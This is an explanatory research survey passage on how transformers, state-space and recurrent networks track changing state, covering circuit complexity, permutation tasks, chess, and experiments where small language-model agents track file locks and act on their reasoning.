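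The order of updates matters for the balls, but that alone doesn't make a problem hard. With three objects, every rearrangement is a rotation by zero, one or two places, sometimes followed by a flip. Each flip reverses the direction of later rotations. A solver can check, for all updates at once, whether an odd number of flips came before each one. It then reverses the affected rotations and adds up all the rotations. This takes a few rounds of counting, however long the sequence is. The same kind of solution works for four objects but not for five.

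### Two classes of circuits

A circuit is a network of simple gates that read and output zeros and ones. Its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another.

The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each gate can read any number of inputs, and some are threshold gates, which output 1 if at least $k$ of their inputs are 1.

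The light-switch problem is in TC0. For a sequence of $n$ entries, one level of threshold gates checks whether there was at least one flip, at least two, and so on up to $n$. The next level uses pairs of these results to check whether there was exactly one flip, exactly three, exactly five, and so on. A final gate outputs 1 if any of those checks succeeded. A longer sequence needs more gates but no more levels.

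In the class NC1, each gate reads a small, fixed number of inputs, but the circuit's depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds a constant number of levels. NC1 contains every problem in TC0, and most complexity theorists believe it also contains problems outside TC0, a conjecture written TC0 ≠ NC1.

If the conjecture is true, the five-ball problem is outside TC0. Barrington proved in the 1980s that a very simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. A constant-depth threshold circuit for the five balls would therefore solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

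Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, described the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 as still open after about 40 years. That could change quickly, because AI systems have begun to settle old questions about circuits. In late November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, discussed proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. Those proofs do not by themselves settle whether TC0 ≠ NC1.

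### Why transformers and early state-space models fall in TC0

A transformer's layers mostly compute weighted sums over tokens, and constant-depth threshold circuits can add up any number of terms. Each layer, and therefore any fixed stack of layers, corresponds to a circuit of constant depth. The proof assumes that the number of bits per activation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

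State-space models seem better suited to tracking. They read tokens in order and update a stored list of numbers $h_t$:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, and the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ determine how much of the old list and the new input to keep. Expanding the formula shows that the first input contributes $A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1$ to the list after three tokens, so the hard part is computing long products of the $A$ matrices.

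In S4, an early state-space model, all these matrices are the same, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, a later model, each matrix is diagonal, so it multiplies each stored number by a separate factor without mixing the numbers. Merrill and colleagues proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product. If TC0 ≠ NC1, neither these models nor transformers can solve the five-ball problem for every sequence length.

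They also showed that following a chess game can be as hard as the five-ball problem if each move gives only its starting and ending squares. Their position has a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8. To swap the rook and the queen on c8, Black plays the rook from a8 to a7, the queen from c8 to c6, the rook to c7, the queen to a6, the rook to c8 and the queen to a8. Meanwhile, White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Sequences like this can produce any rearrangement of the five black pieces, so a network that could follow every such game could also solve the five-ball problem.

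The wording of a task also affects its difficulty. Stories about people trading coins can encode the five-ball problem, but Kim and Schuster's box task, as originally worded, cannot.

These results concern inputs of unlimited length and do not give a length at which a particular model will fail. For any maximum length, some fixed number of layers is enough. The number of layers required is what matters in practice, and it grows surprisingly slowly as the history gets longer.

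### Eight swaps in three rounds

Suppose someone exchanges the balls in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 2 and 3, 1 and 5, and finally 2 and 5. Following the balls one swap at a time takes eight steps. The associative method instead combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then combines the pairs into fours and the fours into eight:

| Round | Swaps combined | Balls starting in places 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 move to |
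|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 5, 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 2, 4, 3, 1, 5 |
| 1 | 5 and 6 | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 |
| 1 | 7 and 8 | 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 5, 4, 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 2, 3, 5, 1, 4 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 |

In the second round, for example, the first pair of swaps moves the ball from place 1 to place 5, and the second pair leaves it there. The four calculations in the first round don't depend on each other, so they can happen at the same time, and so can the two in the second round. Eight swaps therefore take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty.

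A transformer can combine updates in rounds, with one round per layer. After layer $l$, the activations at each token describe the combined effect of the last $2^l$ updates. The next layer doubles that range by retrieving the result from $2^l$ tokens earlier and combining it with the current one.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that the base-2 logarithm of the context length is only 16 to 20 for contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens. Large language models have dozens of layers, so a lack of depth need not prevent them from tracking five balls through a long history. They must also learn to use their layers this way.

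With this method, the second layer's activations at the eighth swap represent the effect of swaps 5 to 8, not an arrangement of balls. A probe for the current arrangement would fail at that layer, even though the network needs only one more layer to compute it.

### What trained transformers learn

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues tested whether transformers learn this method. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, of either three or five objects, and trained small transformers to give the arrangement after every update. They considered four methods the networks might use, each of which predicts a different pattern when probes look for the correct arrangement at each of the $T$ points in a sequence:

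| Method | What the network does | Arrangements a probe can read at layer $l$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one more update per layer | About $l$ of $T$ |
| Parallel | Computes the answer in a constant number of layers | All, after a few layers |
| Associative | Doubles the number of combined updates at each layer | About $2^l$ of $T$ |
| Parity-associative | Computes parity in a few layers and the rest by doubling | About $2^l$ of $T$, but the parity of all after a few layers |

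The parity of an arrangement is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach. Each swap flips the parity, so tracking it in the five-ball problem is the same as solving the light-switch problem. The eight swaps above must produce an even arrangement, which leaves 60 of the 120 possibilities.

Li and colleagues also used patching. They took two sequences that differed only in their first update, ran the model on one, and replaced the activations for the first several tokens at one layer with those from the other sequence. If the information about the first update has already moved to later tokens, the replacement has no effect. The number of early tokens that stop mattering should grow steadily with depth under the sequential method and exponentially under the associative one. All the earlier tokens should stop mattering after a few layers under the parallel method.

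In both probing and patching, some networks matched the associative pattern and others matched the parity-associative one. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential method, or of the parallel method even for three objects, where a constant number of layers is enough in theory. In parity-associative networks, patching in the middle layers often produced arrangements with the wrong parity, as expected if parity had already reached the last token but the rest of the information had not. These networks also had attention heads in early layers that picked out the odd updates.

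Two networks whose training differed only in the order of the examples could learn different methods. Pythia models already trained on ordinary text tended to learn the associative method, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-associative one. When a network was first trained to predict parity, that training reliably pushed it towards the parity-associative method.

The associative networks generally did better on longer sequences than the parity-associative ones. Both kinds were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, then their accuracy dropped steeply. In the parity-associative networks, which use parity as a shortcut and a second method to work out the rest of the arrangement, parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the full arrangement did.

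A network may not learn a constant-depth solution to a problem even when the problem is in TC0. In their 2024 experiments, Merrill and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 60 updates each: the even rearrangements of five objects, a set in which order matters but TC0 circuits suffice, and addition on a 60-hour clock. On the first two sets, where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew.

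Li and colleagues caution that a network using a given method must show the patterns they found, but that the patterns don't prove a network uses that method. The networks had also been trained specifically on permutations. The general language models that Tang and colleagues tested on boxes showed no sign of updating the boxes step by step.

### Writing the state down

Written reasoning removes the limit on depth because the model's output becomes its next input. If the balls start as A B C D E, the model can write C B A D E after the first swap and C B E D A after the second, and continue until it reaches B D C A E. To write each line, it has to find the previous arrangement and apply one swap. A constant number of layers is enough for that, and the number of lines can grow with the number of swaps.

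*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that transformers with written reasoning are Turing complete, so with enough steps they can carry out any computation a computer can. These proofs rely on the network's ability to look up earlier text.

The extra tokens must carry results forward. Blank tokens let the transformer do more calculations in parallel, but they don't feed the top layer's output back into the bottom layer. Even with many blank tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0.

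The theory shows that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained model will write correct states or use them. Writing out the states also takes time and space. At five tokens per arrangement, writing the arrangement after each of a thousand swaps would take 5,000 tokens, whereas the associative method could handle the swaps in ten layers.

Revealing the state in the text also makes the task easier to learn. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the five-ball problem into Python sessions. The commands in a session rearrange the values of five variables, and occasional print statements reveal some of them. The researchers trained a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 transformer on sessions of 64 commands. When the commands were simple swaps, its accuracy fell quickly as the prints went from following every command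 to following every fourth. When each command could rearrange all five values, the model didn't learn the task.

### Recurrent layers that can swap

A recurrent neural network carries a state from one token to the next. Traditional recurrent networks apply a non-linear function at every step, and a single layer can track five balls through a sequence of any length. But the steps must be computed in order, which makes training on long texts slow.

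Linear recurrent networks avoid this wait. They use the same kind of update as state-space models, and because two consecutive linear updates combine into one, hardware can process them in pairs, then fours, then eights, as in the table of swaps. But to track the balls, the network needs matrices that depend on the input and can exchange stored numbers. S4's matrices don't depend on the input, and Mamba's can't exchange stored numbers.

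DeltaNet, a more recent design, uses matrices of the form

$$A = I - \beta k k^\top$$

where $I$ leaves the stored numbers unchanged, $k$ is a direction of length 1 that the network computes from the current token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. Take two stored numbers and let $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The matrices for $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ are

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

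If the stored numbers are 3 and 7, the first matrix turns them into 5 and 5, so you can no longer tell which was which. The second swaps them, giving 7 and 3.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. Both matrices preserve the sum of the two numbers, so one eigenvalue is 1. The other, $1 - \beta$, scales their difference. A swap reverses the difference, from −4 to 4 in this example, so it requires an eigenvalue of −1. The original DeltaNet kept $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so its eigenvalues were never negative. Allowing $\beta$ to reach 2 makes an eigenvalue of −1, and therefore a swap, possible. It also lets the network track a light switch by multiplying a stored number by −1 at each flip.

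Siems and colleagues compared this extended DeltaNet with the original and with a transformer, each with 280 million parameters, on Python sessions of up to 64 commands. The extended version learned to track the variables perfectly in all five training runs and continued to do so in longer sessions. The transformer never learned the task.

A single head in layer 12 did the tracking. It kept $\beta$ near 2 for most tokens, and restricting it to non-negative eigenvalues sharply reduced accuracy. Restricting any other head in that layer made no difference. Othello-GPT, by contrast, seems to compute the board state from many local rules.

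The Python sessions show every update, but real programs often don't. Suppose a program exchanges the values of $a$ and $b$ with probability one half, and the session doesn't show whether it did. The observer's belief state then assigns probability one half to each order. If the program next prints $a$ and its value hasn't changed, the observer raises the probability of the original order to 1.

That last step divides by the probability that remains, which a linear update can't do. If the network only removes the excluded possibility, the remaining probability is left at one half instead of being scaled back up to one. After 20 rounds of hidden exchanges and prints, it would be about one millionth. Siems and colleagues prove that this shrinkage can be exponential, so rounding may eventually erase a linear network's belief. A non-linear network can rescale the probabilities at every step.

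Non-linear recurrence also gives more computational power. In experiments by Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, only non-linear recurrent networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph were connected. But the best known parallel versions need more depth, roughly the square of the logarithm of the context length. For contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens, that is 256 to 400 levels instead of 16 to 20.

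### Combining recurrence and attention

A recurrent network has to fit everything it may need later into a stored state of fixed size. A transformer can use attention to look up any earlier token, so it is better at retrieving one item from a long list. Some tasks need both state tracking and retrieval. For example, a model might have to predict the result of a program that stores a long list of bits and five variables that point to places in it, swaps the variables many times, and then outputs the bit that variable $a$ points to.

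Merrill, Li and colleagues prove that a hybrid network, with both recurrent and attention layers, can solve this problem for any number of bits and swaps. A recurrent network alone cannot, and neither can a transformer if TC0 ≠ NC1. In their experiments, the hybrid was nearly perfect at every size tested, up to 128 swaps, while the transformer and the recurrent network both got worse at larger sizes. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy at 128 swaps was 57 percent, barely better than guessing a bit at random.

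The team then trained Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion parameters and three recurrent layers for every attention layer. They compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size trained in a similar way. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent less training text. After the researchers extended both models' context windows by the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9 percent on a test of retrieval from 64,000-token texts, compared with 70.9 percent for Olmo 3.

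These gains don't show that better state tracking helps with ordinary work. Following variables was the main example of what the new layers could do, but after the second stage of training, Olmo Hybrid scored only slightly higher than Olmo 3 on coding tests (32.9 versus 32.1). The team hypothesizes that the gains come from a more expressive network learning more of the many small tasks contained in ordinary text. Several other hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use similar recurrent layers without negative eigenvalues.

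### Following random chess games

As a test of state tracking, chess falls between artificial swaps and ordinary text. For *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons trained a transformer and three recurrent designs on 10 million human games, with each move written as its starting and ending squares. After every move, the network had to give the contents of all 64 squares and 11 further facts, such as whose turn it was, which castling moves remained possible and how many moves the players had made. An answer counted as correct only if every item was right.

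The networks then followed new human games and games of random legal moves. Random games are much longer, with an average of 328 moves, counting each player's moves separately, compared with 69 in human games. The researchers therefore also tested random games cut to human lengths. These are the percentages of exactly correct states for two of the four sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
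|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 8 million | 74.4 | 39.1 | 8.6 |
| SLiCE | 8 million | 96.6 | 74.7 | 33.2 |
| Mamba-3 | 9 million | 98.1 | 81.6 | 33.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 8 million | 99.1 | 88.4 | 36.2 |
| Transformer | 37 million | over 99.9 | 97.4 | 72.9 |
| SLiCE | 38 million | over 99.9 | 96.6 | 73.5 |
| Mamba-3 | 43 million | over 99.9 | 99.0 | 81.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 35 million | over 99.9 | 98.7 | 61.2 |

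At the smallest size, about 3 million parameters, the transformer was right 26.7 percent of the time on human games, while the recurrent networks were right 41 to 52 percent of the time. The recurrent designs' clear advantage in small networks mostly disappeared in larger ones. The largest transformer had only six layers and still followed most random games of ordinary length. Chess can encode the five-ball problem, but to identify the piece on a square, a network only has to trace that piece's own moves, which are usually few in a short game.

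Negative eigenvalues also helped less in deeper networks. On random games as long as human games, they raised Gated DeltaNet's accuracy by 8.05 percentage points with two layers and by 2.00 points with four, but lowered it by 0.15 points with six.

Accuracy still fell in long games. In the full random games, the largest Gated DeltaNet was right 86.8 percent of the time between moves 160 and 180, but only 13.2 percent between moves 240 and 260. Much of the problem was counting. Over all the full random games, this network got the whole board right 87.4 percent of the time but the move counters only 65.9 percent. By move 500, every network's exact accuracy was zero, although each still got more than 93 percent of the individual facts right. Human games rarely last that long, so the networks were trained on few or no examples with such high counts.

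### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs?

A network may be able to represent a solution that works for every input length and still learn one that works only for the lengths in its training data. Yang and colleagues studied this problem for tasks with a fixed, finite number of states, such as tracking whether a switch is on or off. They built on evidence that transformers generalize to longer inputs when the task can be expressed in C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting and comparing. They developed a procedure that decides whether C-RASP can express such a task.

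A C-RASP program can check whether a text contains more of one symbol than another, but it can't tell whether a count is odd or even if the count has no upper limit. The light switch therefore falls outside C-RASP, even though it is in TC0. So does a two-value memory, such as a lock that responds to "lock" and "unlock" commands, where each new write replaces the old value and other symbols leave it unchanged. C-RASP programs can check whether brackets match if the nesting depth has a fixed limit.

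Small differences between tasks can affect how well transformers handle texts longer than those they were trained on. Yang and colleagues trained transformers to recognise texts made from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", or from "ab" and "aabb". After training on texts of at most 50 symbols, the networks did much better on one task than on the other when tested on texts of up to 150 symbols. Earlier theories had not explained this difference. The procedure predicted success across a broad set of such tasks better than existing classifications did. Under certain assumptions, theory guarantees success on tasks within C-RASP, but the evidence for failure outside it comes from experiments.

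For the file task, this suggests that a transformer trained on histories with a few lock changes might fail on histories with many, even if each change is easy to understand. Training on longer histories would extend the range of lengths it can handle, but might not produce a method that works at every length.

### What the limits mean for agents

An agent runs its model many times and can write down intermediate results, so the limit on a single pass isn't a limit on the whole agent. The difficulty depends on how many updates have accumulated since the state last appeared in the text. Suppose an agent makes 200 swaps among the names of five configuration files. If it keeps a correct list of which file has which name, it only has to apply one swap at a time. If it has no list and must immediately open the file originally called settings.json, the network has to combine all 200 swaps before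 it can produce the file's current name.

Eight rounds of the associative method would be enough for 200 exchanges, so the theory doesn't predict that a large model must fail. But Li and colleagues' networks learned the method from many examples of this task, and they became unreliable once sequences were slightly longer than those in training. A general model is less likely to have learned the method. Many ordinary histories are easier than this one, because their commands name the files they create or delete.

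An agent can avoid the problem by running a short script, which can replay 200 exchanges in order. But if the history leaves out an update, neither a script nor longer reasoning can recover it, and the agent has to check the files directly.

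## Do agents act on the state they represent, and what does written reasoning change?

An agent in the file task can work out every lock from its history, but it may still try to move a locked file, either because it misjudges whether the file is locked or because it doesn't act on a correct judgment. Mouseli and Moayedi tried to distinguish these failures by varying what the agent writes before each command and what it keeps afterwards.

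The researchers used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with about 8 and 9 billion parameters. Both can either write out reasoning before a command or give the command immediately, so the researchers could switch reasoning on and off without changing the network. An attempt to move or delete a file in /logs counted as a violation if the file was locked. The file system refused these commands, so violations did no damage. The violation rate is the share of all move and delete attempts in /logs that were violations.

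### Reasoning now and keeping old reasoning

Written reasoning could help an agent by giving the model more steps of computation just before it acts, and by leaving text that the model can reread on later turns. To separate these effects, Mouseli and Moayedi compared an agent that never reasons with three that reason before every command. Of those three, one keeps only the command in its prompt afterwards, another keeps the command and the short reply around it, and the third keeps the whole reply and the reasoning. All four keep the full record of commands and observations.

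| Agent | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasons, keeps only commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Reasons, keeps replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasons, keeps replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

In the eight-turn episodes, nearly all of the benefit came from reasoning at the moment of action. It lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points even when the program deleted the reasoning immediately afterwards. Keeping the reasoning lowered the rate by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. The agents that reasoned also completed 74 to 76 percent of tasks, compared with 44 percent for the agent that didn't, so they were not just being more cautious.

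Old reasoning was more useful in episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles, where it cut the violation rate from 4.6 to 1.7 percent and raised the share of completed tasks from 67 to 75 percent. It also helped when the model had to answer immediately. On 400 saved decisions, adding the earlier replies and reasoning to the prompt reduced violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. But Qwen3.5-9B achieved this partly by doing less. It correctly moved log files 24 times, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without the old notes.

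Both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Within the Qwen3 family, reasoning lowered the violation rate at every size tested, but by less at 14 billion parameters (11.5 points) than at 8 billion (20.5 points), because the larger model committed fewer violations without reasoning.

In other tasks, keeping old reasoning can matter much more. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping it raised the scores of two small Qwen3 models by about 3 to 5 percent on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models use software tools. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight open models on the same tasks and deleted their reasoning for all earlier user requests. The effect ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3.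 Size didn't explain the differences, since the effect varied by up to 51.5 points among models with 32 billion parameters.

The file task may understate the value of old reasoning because every event stays in the prompt, so the model can work out the locks again. In longer tool tasks, old reasoning may also contain plans and reasons for earlier choices that can't be recovered from the commands alone. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI recommends carrying old reasoning forward, DeepSeek advises discarding it, and Anthropic's servers remove it from earlier turns.

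### When a note goes out of date

To see what happens when a lock changes after the agent has written a note about it, Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points per model at which an earlier reply correctly described a log file as unlocked and nothing had affected its lock since. They continued each history in two ways, with and without a new notice that the background job had toggled the file. Without the notice, the agent may move the file. With it, the file is locked and any move is a violation. The table gives the number of histories, out of 75, in which the agent tried to move or delete the file:

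| Agent | Qwen3-8B, no toggle | Qwen3-8B, toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, no toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, replies removed | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No reasoning, replies kept | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Reasoning, replies removed | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Reasoning, replies kept | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B treated an outdated note almost like a current one. Keeping its earlier replies raised its violations after the toggle from 10 to 31, even though the prompt ended with the notice that made the note wrong. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file much less often once it was locked. Qwen3.5-9B almost stopped moving the file, and in 36 of the 75 histories it checked the file instead.

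Qwen3-8B still made 21 violations when it reasoned and kept its replies. In all 21 histories, the job had already toggled the same file at least once. In 11, the model wrote in its reasoning that the job had toggled the file "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. The model may have confused the new notice with the old one. In a rerun, the researchers labelled every notice with the command it followed and added a sentence explaining that each notice was a separate event. This halved the violations, from 26 to 13. The labels made no clear difference when the model didn't reason, so clearer records of events may help only if the agent uses reasoning to combine them.

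### Why a correct table of the state is not enough

If reasoning helps only because it works out the locks, giving the model the correct locks should help as much. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by placing different text before the command in 400 saved prompts per model:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B violations | Qwen3.5-9B violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 attempts (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
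| Dots, as many as the tokens in its own reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Its reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct table of every lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| Its own reasoning about this history | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

These rates are not comparable with those for whole episodes, because the prompts come from agents that had reasoned on every earlier turn.

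The table of locks made Qwen3-8B move a file in 148 of the 400 prompts instead of 79, and check a file in only 18 instead of 155. Many of the additional moves were safe, so the violation rate per attempt fell from 49 to 32 percent. But the number of violations rose from 21 to 32, and the model often moved a file that the table listed as locked. To choose a command, the model still has to find a log file that is unlocked and not yet in the archive, and without reasoning it has to do this in a single pass.

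The same problem appears in ordinary episodes. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the last explicit value in the history was "locked" and no toggle had followed, so the model only had to read that value. In separate tests, it almost always reported such values correctly when asked. It also checked files nearly twice as often as the agents that reasoned. Most of its violations therefore came from failing to apply the rule about locked files rather than losing track of a lock.

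The content of old notes matters in a similar way. When Qwen3.5-9B answered without reasoning, keeping only the sentences in the old notes that described a lock reduced its violations from 39 to 24. Keeping only sentences that mentioned both a lock and an action, such as moving or checking the file, reduced violations to 8. The difference was not clear for Qwen3-8B. The researchers sorted the sentences by keyword, so the categories are rough.

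### Giving an agent the wrong reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi also tested whether the agent follows its reasoning when the reasoning contradicts its history. They made pairs of histories that differed only in the opening lock of one log file, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning between the two histories.

In 114 pairs of histories, one version had the file locked and the other had it unlocked, and the lock never changed within a history. Using its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of the unlocked versions and none of the locked ones. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Switching the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the outcome in at most two pairs. So the model acted on the reasoning even though its prompt contained the correct lock state.

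Another 122 pairs included one toggle, so the file's current lock state was the opposite of its opening state. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file more often when it was now locked (17 versions) than when it was now unlocked (4 versions). With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 locked versions and 37 unlocked ones. With the swapped reasoning, it moved the file in 39 locked versions.

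Qwen3.5-9B behaved differently after a toggle. In 303 pairs, reasoning reduced its moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 but barely changed its moves of the unlocked file, from 13 to 12. Reasoning made this model more cautious but did not help it find the files that had become safe to move.

The researchers swapped "locked" and "unlocked" wherever the model's finished reasoning explicitly described the file, and left the rest unchanged. This changed whether the model moved the file in only one pair. One edited text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with a decision not to touch it, and the model left the file alone. The command seems to follow the plan in the reasoning. Because the edits came after the model had written its plan, they don't show whether a different lock status would have led to a different plan.

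### Asking the model about the lock

One way to find out what an agent believes is to ask it. Mouseli and Moayedi added a question about one file's lock to the prompt and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s = \log p(\text{locked}) - \log p(\text{unlocked})$$

A higher score means that the model leans more towards "locked". AUROC, the measure used to summarise the scores, is the probability that a randomly chosen locked file scores higher than a randomly chosen unlocked one. Suppose two locked files score 2 and 1, and two unlocked files score 1.5 and −1. The locked file scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC below 0.5 means that unlocked files tend to score higher than locked ones.

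Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.99 for locks that had not changed since their value last appeared in the history. After an odd number of toggles, its AUROC was 0.28, so its answers favoured the old value. Reasoning first raised this to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after an odd number of toggles with or without reasoning, barely better than guessing, even though reasoning greatly reduced its violations. Its answers about the lock therefore don't reliably indicate how safely it acts.

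Linear probes did no better. On files whose last stated value was out of date, the probes for Qwen3-8B had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.61, depending on the layer. Across all cases, they were right about as often as a simple classifier that uses only the words in the prompt (79 versus 77 percent, with locked and unlocked cases weighted equally). The activations at that point may contain little information about the locks beyond what those words provide.

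### Good moves that the agent doesn't choose

Two studies of navigation looked for cases where an agent chooses badly even though its activations contain enough information to choose well. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid within 24 steps. It could see only the four neighbouring cells, but every prompt included a map of all the cells seen so far, so it didn't have to remember them. The models succeeded on only 13 to 58 percent of maps and often moved back and forth between the same cells.

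The researchers then trained linear probes to estimate how far the agent would be from the goal after each possible move, using only the cells it had seen and treating the rest as free. They also tested the models in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that matches a description. There they let the model continue 40 times from each of several products it might click, and trained probes to predict which click led to the better average result. The table gives the share of decisions on which the probe and the model disagreed about the better option:

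| Model | Grid: only probe right | Grid: only model right | Shop: only probe right | Shop: only model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

On the grid, the probes were right in nearly every case where the model chose a worse move. They had an advantage because they were trained on the correct distances and the map was in the prompt. But they also did well where a known obstacle blocked the direct route. Finding a detour requires combining several facts about the map, which a linear probe can't easily do, so the network had probably done much of this computation. The evidence from the shop is weaker because comparing the words in the product and the description already worked well there.

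Pushing the activations in the direction the probe read had small and inconsistent effects on the model's choices. Luo and colleagues got better results with a direction learned from how activations change when the prompt marks a cell as blocked instead of free. They used the probe to pick the better move and this direction to push the model towards it, which raised success on 100 new maps from 14 to 30 percent for the smallest model, from 58 to 64 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 percent for the largest. Their controller also replaced any move that would hit a known obstacle, which may account for part of the gain. In the shop, the largest model's average reward rose from 0.36 to 0.45 out of 1.

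Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured whether reasoning brings the action closer to the agent's beliefs. Their agent, also GPT-OSS-20B, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid that it could see in full. Probes gave a probability $q(s)$ for each possible state $s$, and a separate model estimated from the agent's own choices how much it valued each state, $g(s)$. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $T(s,a)$, the belief-action gap is

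$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\, g(T(s,a')) - \sum_s q(s)\, g(T(s,a))$$

Suppose the probes give probability 0.8 to one cell and 0.2 to another. Moving up leads to a state worth 1 if the agent is in the first cell and 0 if it is in the second, and these values are reversed for moving left. Moving up is therefore worth 0.8 on average and moving left 0.2, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

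Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. But the probes' accuracy at identifying the agent's exact cell also fell, from 34.8 percent before reasoning to 13.1 percent after, possibly because the last tokens of the reasoning are mostly about the decision. This makes the smaller gap harder to interpret, because a vaguer belief tends to make the possible moves look more alike, which shrinks the gap even if the agent chooses no better. The average loss compared with the best move in each possible state fell only from 0.681 to 0.582, and it hardly changed on states that the probes had not seen in training. The estimated values were also unreliable. They predicted the agent's own move only 29.2 percent of the time before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves.

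### Beliefs about an opponent

In strategic games, the state includes things the model can't observe directly, such as how an opponent tends to play. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models choose between actions A and B over several rounds against an opponent that chose A with a fixed, hidden probability. The prompt gave the payoffs and all past choices. Suppose A scores 6 points against A and 2 against B, while B scores 3 against A and 5 against B. If the opponent plays A 70 percent of the time, A scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points on average, and B scores 3.6.

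The researchers trained linear probes to estimate the opponent's strategy from the model's activations just before it chose an action, then calculated which action would have the highest payoff if the estimate were right. Over 1,000 games, that action would have had a higher payoff than the action the model chose about 95 percent of the time, for each of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

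That figure exaggerates the problem, because a model that gives even a small probability to the worse action falls slightly short in almost every game. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama achieved only 34.4 percent of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have achieved 96.2 percent of the rest. The models mainly failed to act on evidence that was easy to summarise, since the estimate is close to the share of rounds in which the opponent has played A, and a probe could read it almost as well from the raw record of the game.

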